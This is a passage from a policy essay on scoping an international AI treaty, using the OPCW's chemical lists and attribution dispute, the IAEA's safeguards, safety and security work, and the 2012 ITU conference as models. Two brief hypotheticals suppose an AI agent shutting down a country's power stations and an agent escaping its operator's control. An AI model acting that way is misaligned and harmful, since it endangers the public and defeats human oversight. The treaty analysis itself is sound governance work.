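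Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia made a rival proposal to add five, according to CBW Events, which publishes daily reports from the treaty's meetings. Both proposals included the Salisbury chemical. The Council backed the three-country proposal in January 2019 and turned down Russia's in February, after many delegations had questioned whether the fifth family met the criteria. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the Conference. Members adopted both by consensus there on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Schedule 1 gained four new entries, so the fifth family had been dropped before adoption.

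Listing the new chemicals gave the OPCW the right to monitor them, down to milligrams in the case of Schedule 1, but did not change what the treaty prohibited. That made agreement easier, because Britain and Russia could agree on which chemicals to list without resolving whether Russia was responsible for the attack, as Britain claimed.

The update took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay did little harm because using a Novichok was already illegal. AI developers replace their leading models several times in such a period. If an AI treaty's technical list determined what the body could act on, a similar delay would leave dangerous models off the list. This is another reason to list the dangers in the articles and leave only technical details to the annexes.

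### Tear gas, anaesthetics and the police

The treaty lets police use riot control agents, such as tear gas, on crowds at home, which keeps the OPCW out of its members' internal politics. Article I bans these agents only as a method of warfare. A government must tell the OPCW which riot control chemicals it holds, but not when or on whom it uses them, and the OPCW doesn't judge whether it should have used them. This suits governments that want to keep order at home, but it also limits the treaty, since people gassed by police at a demonstration can't turn to the OPCW.

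The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. It doesn't define law enforcement, and the phrase "including domestic riot control" implies that the term covers more than riot control. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement in the Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The department also said it had long suspected some countries of using the law enforcement exemption to hide work on weapons.

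On 1 December 2021 the Conference voted by 85 to 10 to narrow the exemption. A group of 52 states, including Australia, Germany and Japan, had sponsored the text (OPCW, 2021). The decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (OPCW, 2021), starts from Article II, which lets police use toxic chemicals only in types and quantities that fit law enforcement. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that chemicals acting on the central nervous system can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently and the dose has to work fast. Under the decision, spraying them is therefore "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision doesn't affect other permitted uses of these chemicals, such as anaesthesia in hospitals, and police can still use tear gas.

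The sponsors presented this as a clarification that imposed no new obligations (quoted in Dando, 2020). Russia had asked instead for a long study of the terms involved, and in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the Iranian delegation to the OPCW complained of "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". After the vote, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the Russian state news agency TASS that the decision did not identify the chemicals it meant and that about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, medicine and elsewhere. But the general purpose criterion never names chemicals either. A Russian diplomat also argued, in another TASS report, that the OPCW can decide only by consensus, but the treaty provides for a two-thirds vote when consensus fails.

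The sponsors' reading of the treaty is the better one, but the 85 states in favour were fewer than half of the members, and they changed the practical boundary between the OPCW's business and domestic policing without amending the treaty. An AI treaty with an exemption for "public security" would face the same two dangers. A government could use the exemption to protect a dangerous system, and a majority trying to stop it could lead the body to judge how that government keeps order. Drafters could reduce both dangers by defining the exemption in the treaty's articles, where only an amendment could change it.

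### The 2018 fight over naming the guilty

Until 2018 the OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no team of its own to identify the attacker. Its Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, had a mandate only to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* explains. In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team implicated the Syrian government in four of the six incidents it investigated, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the extension of its mandate.

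States that wanted the work to continue turned to the OPCW, where no member has a veto over ordinary decisions. Ahmet Üzümcü, then its Director-General, called the lack of attribution (identifying who carried out an attack) a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Eleven states asked for a special session of the Conference, with support from a third of the members, as the treaty requires.

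The session took place in The Hague on 26 and 27 June 2018, with 152 states present. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that even the agenda was put to a vote, and it was adopted by 98 to 9. Britain put forward a draft decision. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi, and Burundi withdrew that draft after the British one passed.

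The British text passed by 82 votes to 24. It needed 71, given that 106 states voted for or against. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, also counts 26 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against, but so did India, South Africa, the Philippines and Botswana, so the opposition extended beyond Syria's allies.

Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, instructed the organization's staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The instruction covered cases where the Fact-Finding Mission found that use was at least likely, and cases on which the joint team had not reported. The staff were to send their findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. Paragraph 20 let the Director-General help any member that asked for expertise in identifying who was behind a chemical attack on its own territory.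 Paragraph 19 used the broadest language, praising independent investigations "with a view to facilitating universal attribution", but it had the least legal force because it didn't instruct anyone to act.

Russia called the decision unlawful. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argues that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute responsibility and that the Conference could not create one by voting. In the ministry's view, members would have to amend the treaty, because attribution imposed commitments they had not accepted when they signed. The ministry also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major element of that power. Since one negative vote defeats an amendment, Syria alone could have blocked Russia's preferred route.

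The majority set out its legal reply in the decision's preamble. Under Article VIII, the Conference may decide on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" and must act to promote the treaty's purpose and review compliance. The staff must carry out verification and report doubts about compliance that they can't resolve. A member that uses a chemical weapon breaks the treaty, so identifying that member is part of reviewing compliance. The decision also left any punishment to other organs, which weakens Russia's claim about coercion.

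Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, sides largely with the critics. He grants that Article VIII describes the OPCW's tasks broadly and that attribution is not inherently outside them, but he doubts whether any particular organ has the power to do it. Under the doctrine of implied powers, the International Court of Justice has allowed UN organs to do things that the UN Charter doesn't mention, provided that these belong to a kind of activity it does authorise. He thinks attribution fails that test because it involves establishing what a state did in a war, whereas verification involves checking whether a state's declarations about its stocks are true. He adds that a procedurally correct vote can't give an organ a power it lacks.

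His line between stocks and conduct is too sharp. The treaty's verification annex has a part on investigating alleged use, so the inspectors' work always included some conduct in war. But investigating whether an attack happened is a narrower task than investigating who ordered it, and the drafters expressly provided only for the first. The majority's reading is defensible, and so is the view that such a significant new power needed an amendment. The Conference or the Council could ask for the Court's advice, with the UN General Assembly's approval, but the states that lost the vote could not do so on their own.

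### More functions and less agreement

The new power has grown less than its opponents feared. In November 2018, when Russia and its allies failed to curb it, The Moscow Times (2018) reported that a team of ten would start on Syria and that its powers would later extend to attacks worldwide. That had not happened by November 2025, when the Director-General told members that the authority covered "Syria, and only Syria", according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). He said that universal attribution had been "out of the question" in 2018, that paragraph 19 expressed a principle, and that members would have to decide on any other country case by case. A more ambitious official could have used paragraph 19 to claim wider authority, and the same two-thirds majority could still grant that authority to his successor.

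The subject stayed the same throughout these changes. Attribution, help with national investigations and the new police rule all concern toxic chemicals that someone uses, or might use, as weapons. SIPRI (2020) describes the 2018 decisions as creating several new tasks for the OPCW, but none of them extended its work to pollution, drugs or factory safety.

The dispute over attribution weakened consensus among OPCW members. The 2019 budget included money for attribution in Syria, with about €1.3 million more to come from voluntary contributions, so members who thought the work illegal had to help pay for it. CBW Events' *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership* (2019) reports that members had to vote on the next budget in November 2019, the day after they had agreed on the Novichok entries. In April 2021 China complained that some countries were forcing votes for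 geopolitical ends and hurting the OPCW's reputation, according to *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV+. Russia was still protesting in October 2025 that its opponents had "pushed through" attribution by a vote, according to TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization’s credibility*.

The 2018 decision was one of several causes. Members were already divided over the war in Syria and the Salisbury attack, and some would have fought over the budget anyway. But in one week of 2019 they agreed on which nerve agents to list and still couldn't agree on the budget, which suggests that they were quarrelling over the OPCW's functions rather than its subject.

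Rivals in an AI body could have a similar dispute over its functions. Suppose the body may test models for weapons uplift, and an AI agent then shuts down a country's power stations. Members would soon want the body to establish who was behind the agent. If the treaty said nothing about attribution, they would repeat the 2018 argument over that power, this time with the United States or China as the likely accused. Drafters should state in the treaty whether the body may attribute such incidents.

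### Why the OPCW stayed narrow

Some evidence suggests that good drafting kept the OPCW narrow. The general purpose criterion covered Novichoks and chlorine, so members never had to widen the treaty's subject to keep up with chemistry. Any state can block a change to Article II. Article XI also forbids members to use the treaty as grounds for measures it doesn't provide for or permit, although this binds governments, not the OPCW.

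Other parts of the text are loose. The Conference can decide "any questions" related to the treaty, and its duty to foster peaceful cooperation "in the field of chemical activities" could have supported work on industrial safety or the chemicals trade. This wording allowed a much broader organisation, but members made little use of it. In 2018, a large majority wanted the organisation to do more, and the text did not prevent it. They wanted a new function within the same subject, so the episode can't show whether Article II would have prevented members from widening the subject. The disputes since then don't test this either.

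Three other explanations deserve at least as much weight. The first is that the taboo on chemical weapons is older than the treaty. Governments had banned the use of poison gas in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, 68 years before they signed the convention, and the convention's preamble builds on that ban. Even when Russia contested the OPCW's powers in 2018, it did not defend chemical weapons. The second is that chemicals are easy to identify, since a laboratory can recognise their structure and an inspector can weigh them. The third is that few governments wanted anything else from the OPCW. Those worried about polluted rivers or illegal drugs had other treaties and organisations to turn to.

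The taboo carries over to AI in part. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, observes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of agreement that nuclear weapons were a real danger, which was plain after their use in the Second World War, and that experts still disagreed about the threat from AI. The United States and China have moved closer on this since then, at least in what they say. A treaty covering weapons uplift can draw on the existing taboos on chemical and biological weapons, because it would only extend a ban that most states already accept, but loss of control has no such history.

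Identification is harder, because the same model serves permitted and forbidden purposes. The developer of a general chatbot would pass a test of its own purpose, because it can truthfully say that it intends the model for study and business. The danger comes from a user with a different purpose. Chlorine can also be stolen from a waterworks, but the thief gets only one tank, while anyone who downloads an open model gets a complete copy. The quantity test also fails, because a single copy can help every poisoner who has access to it.

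An AI treaty could use access in place of quantity, by requiring that the people who can use a dangerous capability, and the safeguards around it, fit the purpose the developer claims. A vaccine laboratory that lets 20 screened scientists use a model for designing pathogens would pass, but a company that offered the same model on a public website would fail. A company that trained a "customer service" model on methods for growing anthrax would also fail, because that type of training doesn't fit the purpose. Chinese laboratories that release open models would quickly see that the rule is hardest on them, because they can't screen users after release. Drafters would have to limit the rule to capabilities that testing had shown to be dangerous, and few ordinary open models would then fail.

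The OPCW has faced little demand for other work, but an AI body would face a lot. Governments already want international help with AI-generated abuse images, job losses and access to chips, and some want help with social order. Inspectors who could examine the most widely used models for weapons uplift could use much the same equipment to examine how those models answer political questions. The OPCW's inspectors have never had access to anything that so many governments wanted to control for other reasons.

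## Deciding what the body may do: the IAEA's safeguards, safety and security work

Governments have asked far more of the IAEA than of the OPCW. The agency began work in Vienna in 1957 and has 180 members. It helps hospitals and farmers use radiation, and three of its other remits deal with danger. Under safeguards, it inspects uranium and plutonium to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safety work, such as writing standards for reactors, aims to prevent accidents. It also advises countries on security, which means preventing theft and sabotage. All three remits can cover the same drum of uranium, but states have accepted compulsory inspection only for safeguards.

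### What the Statute authorises

The agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, dates from October 1956. Under Article II, the agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses assistance it provides, requests or supervises for a military purpose. A general ban on military use was out of reach because the United States and the Soviet Union, both founding members, were building nuclear bombs.

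Most of the functions in Article III promote nuclear technology through research, supplies, training and the exchange of information. Paragraph A.5 adds safeguards and paragraph A.6 adds safety standards. Both apply automatically only to projects the agency supplies or supervises. For anything else, a state has to ask for them. The agency has very strong powers over its own projects, including access for inspectors "at all times to all places and data", but these mattered little in practice because countries with nuclear technology preferred to sell it directly.

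The IAEA's Statute does not list nuclear security among the agency's functions. The word "security" appears in its articles only in references to the UN Security Council and to international peace and security. The nearest provision, in Article IX, requires the agency to protect material in its own possession from theft, sabotage and seizure, but gives it no role in guarding members' stocks.

Members have never changed these purposes or functions. According to the IAEA's French edition of the Statute, amendments took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and all concerned Article VI, which covers the composition of the Board of Governors. The Board runs the agency between annual conferences. The agency's work has therefore expanded for almost seventy years under the original wording of its purposes and functions.

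### Safeguards grew by separate consent

Safeguards at first applied to individual facilities. The Board's first rules, in 1961, covered only small research reactors, and it extended them to larger plants during the 1960s. Inspectors could check a reactor that a country had imported under safeguards, but not one it had built itself.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection much broader. It requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement with the IAEA that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards, a duty that the IAEA's Statute does not impose. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but not to the treaty, so inspectors see only the facilities that each government has placed under safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty either, although each has volunteered some civilian sites.

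For twenty years inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. This approach failed in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement and let inspectors into its declared sites while secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they were visiting. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors exceptional rights there.

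Agency officials then separated the improvements that existing agreements allowed, such as environmental sampling in places open to inspectors, from those that needed new legal authority. The Board endorsed the permitted improvements in 1995. For the others, it approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997 that each state could accept or refuse. A state with a protocol must report on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and must give inspectors access to more places at short notice.

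This method left gaps. Iran signed a protocol in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. But no government could complain that a majority had imposed the protocol on it, as Russia did about the OPCW's attribution power. The inspectors' powers grew, but safeguards still covered only one subject, the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and drew conclusions for 175 states (IAEA, 2025). But even a binding right of inspection depends on physical access to sites. The bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026). In February 2026 the agency stopped all field verification in Iran, according to a statement to the Board by the head of the IAEA (2026).

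### Safety relies on standards and peer review

The Statute clearly authorizes the agency's safety work but gives it weaker powers there than in safeguards. The agency's safety standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists. Otherwise, governments decide for themselves whether to adopt them.

In April 1986 the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Within five months states had adopted two conventions through the IAEA, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on emergency help. They probably agreed so quickly because neither convention set rules for how governments ran their reactors.

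The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does address how reactors are run, took much longer. States adopted it in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. Its members must have a regulator, license their civilian nuclear power plants and assess the plants' safety. Every three years each government submits a report, and the others question it at a review meeting. The convention doesn't provide for international inspectors, and the review meeting has no power to close a plant. The preamble makes each state responsible for the safety of nuclear installations under its jurisdiction.

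The Fukushima accident of March 2011 did not change that. IAEA members agreed on an action plan within six months, but it only encouraged governments to invite more expert reviews. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to require safety upgrades at older reactors. In 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. After two disasters, states had accepted a duty to warn one another and answer one another's questions, but they still decided for themselves how safe a reactor had to be.

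The IAEA's practical help has expanded more easily than binding rules. During the war in Ukraine, the agency has kept staff at the country's five nuclear sites. In its Nuclear Security Review 2025, the IAEA reports that in 2024 it widened its assistance to help keep critical energy infrastructure stable, because reactors need a reliable power supply. It also offers medical help to plant workers and helps with the aftermath of the Kakhovka dam's destruction. Each step was sensibly connected to reactor safety, and together they took the agency into electricity supply and disaster relief. An AI body with a general safety function could similarly expand from work on AI models to work on the power grid.

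### Security grew through requests and donations

According to a resolution in the US House of Representatives, the IAEA's security work began with occasional training courses in the 1970s on the physical protection of nuclear material. The agency also published recommendations on the subject that decade. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which took effect in 1987, set rules mainly for material in international transport. Its members amended it in 2005 to cover material and facilities within a country, but the amendment took effect only in 2016. Governments that accept the amendment must protect their material, but they still decide how.

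The agency's own programme grew faster. According to the House resolution, it expanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and nuclear smuggling was reported, and again after the September 2001 attacks. In 2002 the Board approved a plan for security work and a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund to pay for it.

The IAEA's security work remains advisory. The *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) repeats the principle that responsibility for security within a state "rests entirely with that State", and the agency helps on request. In the year to June 2025, it completed nine advisory missions under its three main schemes.

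This advice nevertheless covers a wide range of subjects, including computer security, drones, nuclear forensics and the use of AI in nuclear plants. The agency lent 428 detection instruments to five countries that year and supported four major public events. It has also published an account of how it helped Cameroon with security at the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament. One research project concerns equipment that can detect radioactive material "and Other Contraband". None of this required a government to accept a new duty, so few governments had a strong reason to object.

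### Who pays for each remit

The agency's regular budget comes from dues that all members must pay. Extra-budgetary money comes from donors, who usually decide what it is for. Technical cooperation, the agency's aid programme, has its own fund, with a yearly target for voluntary contributions. The table gives 2026 amounts from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), excluding capital spending and shared management costs.

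| Remit | What a state must accept | Regular budget | Extra-budgetary money sought | Technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Inspection, under its agreement with the IAEA | €150.1 million | €33.5 million | None |
| Safety | Rules, reports and peer review, under conventions it has joined | €30.4 million | €16.3 million | €34.1 million |
| Security | Duties to protect material, under conventions it has joined; IAEA advice only on request | €7.3 million | €43.0 million | None |

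The extra-budgetary figures are what the agency hopes to raise. If it raised the full amount, regular dues would cover 82% of the safeguards work in the table but only 15% of the security work. Article XIV of the Statute explains part of the difference, since it counts safeguards among the expenses that all members share. Nuclear security had no such protection when donors began to pay for it.

The Board approves the IAEA's overall security plan, but donors to the Nuclear Security Fund decide which parts of it the agency carries out. According to the IAEA, the fund's yearly budget fell from €94 million in 2020 to €20 million in 2022, and was €28 million in 2024. The agency could freely use only 9% of 2024 contributions across its security programme. The fund ended that year with €67 million in reserve, yet some projects that members had named as priorities had no money because donors' conditions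 ruled them out. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists one such conditional payment, meant for work on small reactors, transport and cyber threats.

Compulsory dues also have problems. The US and China account for 45% of the agency's annual budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time, according to Carlson and Tilemann. In its statement on the 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for that year. Members also kept the regular budget for 2026 at the 2025 figure, with no allowance for rising prices. An AI body would probably depend on the same two countries for money, and they would also be the main countries it inspected. Either could slow an inspection without refusing it, by paying its dues late.

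### Why states accepted inspection of materials

Inspecting nuclear material gives each government evidence that its neighbours aren't secretly building bombs, which it can't easily get alone. The inspections are also fairly narrow in scope. Inspectors weigh and sample material, compare the results with the records and look for signs of undeclared work. A country with nothing to hide loses some privacy and money but keeps control of its energy policy.

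A safety inspector with binding powers would have to judge a reactor's design, managers and budget, and could order repairs that cost billions or a shutdown that cuts off part of a country's electricity. A security inspector would need to know where the guards stand and which alarms don't work, and a leak of that information would help thieves. Governments also tend to see accidents and theft as dangers mainly to themselves, although Chernobyl showed that an accident can harm other countries too.

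For AI, these differences suggest that governments would more readily accept checks on computing hardware than inspection of how a laboratory manages its staff or guards its models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one such check for large data centres, where an auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. A government that wanted to regulate content would gain very little from this check, because the auditor never sees a model's output.

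A check on chips would, however, prove less than a check on nuclear material. Inspectors know that highly enriched uranium could go into a bomb, but an auditor who finds ten thousand busy chips can't tell whether they are designing a pathogen or predicting the weather. Belfield also assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing huge amounts of computing power, and concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed. A body that only counted chips would therefore miss much of weapons uplift and loss of control. To find those dangers it would have to test models, and its inspectors could then question a model on any subject, including ones outside the body's mandate.

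### Technical cooperation and the double mandate

Most countries have no reactor for the IAEA to inspect, and many join for other reasons. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, whose member states work together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 146 IAEA members have taken part in technical cooperation, including 35 of the world's least developed countries. The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million for its technical cooperation programme in 2026. Human health, including cancer care, is due to receive €35.2 million of that, slightly more than all the safety projects combined.

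This aid helps explain why the agency has 180 members, and it gives them a reason to stay. Without it, a government with no nuclear power would pay dues mainly so that inspectors could visit other countries. The Statute also makes promoting nuclear energy the agency's leading purpose, so technical cooperation has been part of the bargain from the start.

Belfield wants an International AI Agency with the same double mandate. It would promote research, access and benefit-sharing while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let only countries with certified AI regulation import the most advanced chips. Governments would accept oversight in return for access to scarce hardware, much as Stauffacher would have states negotiate risk duties and access together.

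The argument is strong if the body wants nearly universal membership. If the body offers a small country only inspections of laboratories in California, that country has little reason to join and could host a company that other countries have turned away.

But the IAEA's role in promoting atomic energy has led it to work on a wide range of subjects, currently including plastic pollution, animal diseases that spread to people, food security and ocean acidification. The IAEA marks more than 72% of the projects in its regular programme as contributing to the UN's development goals. All of this fits Article II, which sets no limit on how atomic energy may contribute to "health and prosperity". AI is useful in many more fields than radiation is, so a similar clause in an AI treaty would exclude almost nothing. A government could ask the AI body for help with a system that monitors public opinion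 and describe the system as a tool for prosperity and social harmony.

Promotion also creates a group of members with a lasting interest in expanding it. In May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, called for a budget that reflects the equal importance of promotion, safety and safeguards. It wanted more attention to promotional work and asked the agency to put savings from staff costs into technical cooperation. It did not include security in what it called the "Statutory pillars". The EU emphasised safety, security and safeguards when it discussed the same budget. These positions are reasonable for poorer and richer members respectively, but they mean that a dispute about inspection can turn into one about aid.

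Governments have treated it as a hazard for one national agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The US Congress voted in 1974 to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly for this reason. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member to keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The IAEA has both roles, but the conflict is milder because it doesn't license reactors.

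A catastrophic-risk body needs the double mandate less than the IAEA did. It must have the US and China from the start, and neither would join for a training programme. Chip access, the incentive in Belfield's plan, would probably deter China, because his agreement builds on the American chip export controls that Chinese officials complained about in Geneva. Including it in the body would tie two shared dangers to one of the worst disputes between the US and China.

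Other countries will matter more as computing power spreads, and they will want something in return. Members could provide it through development banks, as Stauffacher proposes, or through a separate fund with its own council. The body itself could offer help that only serves its listed risks, such as training people to test models for weapons uplift. Even that help needs a firm limit, because the IAEA's security programme shows how far technical advice can expand beyond its original purpose. Membership would grow more slowly under this arrangement, and some governments would call the body a club for the powerful. That criticism would be fair, but if the body responded by promoting AI in general, its mandate would soon widen.

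### One function or several

A body with a single function, such as testing models, would be the easiest to keep narrow, but it would be frustrating to work in. Testers who learned that an AI agent had escaped its operator's control could not warn other members unless the treaty allowed it. A short list of functions, each with its own terms of consent, is a better choice.

The core treaty could require members to report serious incidents involving the listed risks. The speed of agreement after Chernobyl suggests that rivals may accept such a duty fairly easily if they can agree on what counts as an incident. Separate protocols could cover model testing and data centre inspection. A state would be bound only by the protocols it had ratified, and a new function would need a new protocol. For example, if Kenya ratified only the core treaty, members could later negotiate a protocol on data centre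 inspection, but they could not vote to impose inspections on Kenya.

Separate consent would also let a dangerous developer look for a country that had accepted nothing. This is a bigger problem than it was for reactors, because a company can rent computing power abroad within minutes. Testing could reduce the problem if it applied to any model developed by a company based in a participating state, wherever the computers are. It would not cover a company that also moved its headquarters.

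Neither the US nor China is likely to accept inspection unless the other does. The IAEA Statute's ratification rule suggests a way to address this. The Statute could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of five named countries, two of which were the US and the Soviet Union. An AI inspection protocol could go further and require ratification by both the US and China. Either country could then prevent inspections from ever starting, but a protocol that lacked either one would leave out many of the most powerful models anyway.

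Binding powers suit questions with fairly definite answers, such as whether a developer reported an incident or ran a required test. Advice suits subjects that governments guard closely, such as how a laboratory protects its models from theft. The IAEA's experience suggests that advisory functions need tight wording too, even though they force nobody to do anything. Its inspectors gained new rights through agreements that states had to accept, while its advisers' work spread to football tournaments and contraband through requests, plans and donations. Drafters should therefore apply the closed list of risks to every function, including advice that a member requests and a donor offers to fund.

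## Writing content out of a treaty: the 2012 ITU conference

An exclusion clause names a subject and forbids it, while a closed list keeps subjects out by not naming them. Governments tried an exclusion clause for content in Dubai in December 2012, when they revised a telecommunications treaty and added this sentence to its first article: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." By the end of the day after they adopted the revision, 55 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty had not signed it.

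### The 1988 Regulations and the pressure to change them

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency in Geneva that grew out of a telegraph union founded in 1865. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and publishes technical standards. Nearly every state belongs to it. In 1988 its members merged two older treaties, on telegraphs and telephones, into the International Telecommunication Regulations. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the American network company Cisco, write that government monopolies carried most international calls at the time, and that few countries had any international internet traffic.

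The Regulations also governed how phone companies paid one another. The company in the country where a call began paid the company in the country where it ended, often at a rate well above cost. People in rich countries made more of the calls, so poor countries earned hard currency. The United States left this system in 1997 and many others followed, and internet calls cut the income further. The internet grew under a clause that let operators make special arrangements outside the treaty's rules.

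By 2012 many governments, for different reasons, wanted the treaty to cover more of what had happened since 1988. Some had lost revenue. African delegations complained that junk email used a large share of their international bandwidth. Others resented American influence over internet names and addresses, which a Californian non-profit managed under a contract with the US government. A few wanted the treaty to recognise their control over what people could read.

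### The rival proposals

Members sent in 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International* (2012). Most came from regional groups, and the compilation that the ITU (2012) circulated shows that they differed widely.

Russia proposed a new article headed "Internet" that would have given states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the assignment of names and addresses, and a sovereign right to regulate the "national Internet segment". A group of post-Soviet states, including Russia, proposed an article on "confidence and security". It would have given the public unrestricted access to telecommunications, except when used to interfere in another state's internal affairs, undermine its sovereignty or public safety, or "divulge information of a sensitive nature". It would also have required operators to identify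 their subscribers. Indonesia made the most direct proposal on content, asking that the treaty recognise each member's right to regulate "the degree of acceptability of information" within its borders.

The Arab states' security article covered cyberattacks, spam, phishing and "other online threats". African states wanted members to harmonise their laws on cybercrime. Both groups combined these security proposals with a financial one, which would have given operators the right to charge companies that offered services over their networks. Tunisia, which had overthrown its president the year before, made an unusual proposal to oblige members to protect freedom of expression online.

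Countries in the Americas took the opposite position through their regional body, CITEL. They opposed changing the Regulations to address security, and supported excluding content, national defence and cybercrime. Europe supported only encouraging operators to make their networks more robust. Canada and the United States also asked the whole conference to settle the treaty's scope before working groups discussed particular articles. This was sensible, because delegates can't judge a security article until they know which companies and activities it covers.

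The definition of spam could determine whether officials had to read messages to identify it. The post-Soviet group defined spam as information sent to many addressees at about the same time without their consent. An official could apply this definition without reading a message. The Arab definition also required the message to be indiscriminate advertising or to have "no meaningful message", so somebody would have to read it to decide. The Asia-Pacific group doubted that spam belonged in the Regulations and suggested dealing with it in a resolution.

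### The last days in Dubai

The conference opened on 3 December. At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and four other governments announced a joint text claiming that states have a right to manage the internet.

Late on 11 December, delegates received the first consolidated draft, which Ermert (2012) describes in *WCIT*, a report from Dubai for the news site Intellectual Property Watch. The draft still contained one clause that would have stopped members from impeding another state's access to internet sites, and another that would have let them manage the names and addresses used on their territory. Both were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed. The draft also included an internet resolution, which would accompany the treaty without forming part of it.

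On 12 December the United States and European countries set out their red lines on scope, and that night they spoke against the resolution. At about 1:30 a.m. the chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a "sense of the room". Delegates held up their nameplates, and he declared that a majority had adopted the resolution. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and its Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had said it would do so in Dubai, according to Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*.

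By the afternoon of 13 December, delegates still had not agreed on which companies the treaty covered, or on two proposed articles. Article 5A dealt with network security and Article 5B with "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", a phrase that had replaced "spam". Many delegations refused to accept 5B while its terms were undefined, and wanted the treaty to state clearly that it did not deal with content.

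The compromise put the content sentence into Article 1.1, alongside a clause on which operators the treaty covered. The ITU credits these two provisions with helping to break the deadlock. Delegates then accepted Articles 5A and 5B in a mild form. Under 5A, members "shall individually and collectively endeavour" to keep international networks secure and robust and to avoid technical harm to them. Under 5B, they "should endeavour" to prevent unsolicited bulk messages from spreading. Neither article mentions cybercrime or information security.

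That evening the conference turned to the preamble. Delegates had agreed on a sentence committing members to apply the Regulations in line with their human rights obligations. Several governments then asked for another sentence recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Pepper and Sharp trace the request to a proposal from Sudan and Cuba, aimed at American and European sanctions. One opponent replied that "human rights are for individuals, not for States".

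Al Ghanim and Touré tried to talk the supporters out of it. After a long debate, Iran called for a vote, the only formal one of the conference, and the majority added the sentence. Al Ghanim declared the whole treaty approved. The United States immediately announced it would not sign, and Britain, Sweden and others followed.

The table compares some of the proposals with the final text in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013). Articles 5A and 5B became Articles 6 and 7 in the final text.

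| Subject | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet governance | Russia: an article giving states equal rights to manage the internet | No mention in the treaty; a separate, non-binding resolution |
| Security | Arab states: measures covering cyberattacks, spam and other online threats | A duty to try to keep networks secure and robust |
| Spam | Brazil and African states: members must ensure that operators act against it | Members "should endeavour" to act; no definition |
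| Access | Cuba: no state may impede another's access to public internet sites | The preamble recognises states' right of access to telecommunication services |
| Content | CITEL: leave it out | One sentence in Article 1.1 |

### Who signed and why others refused

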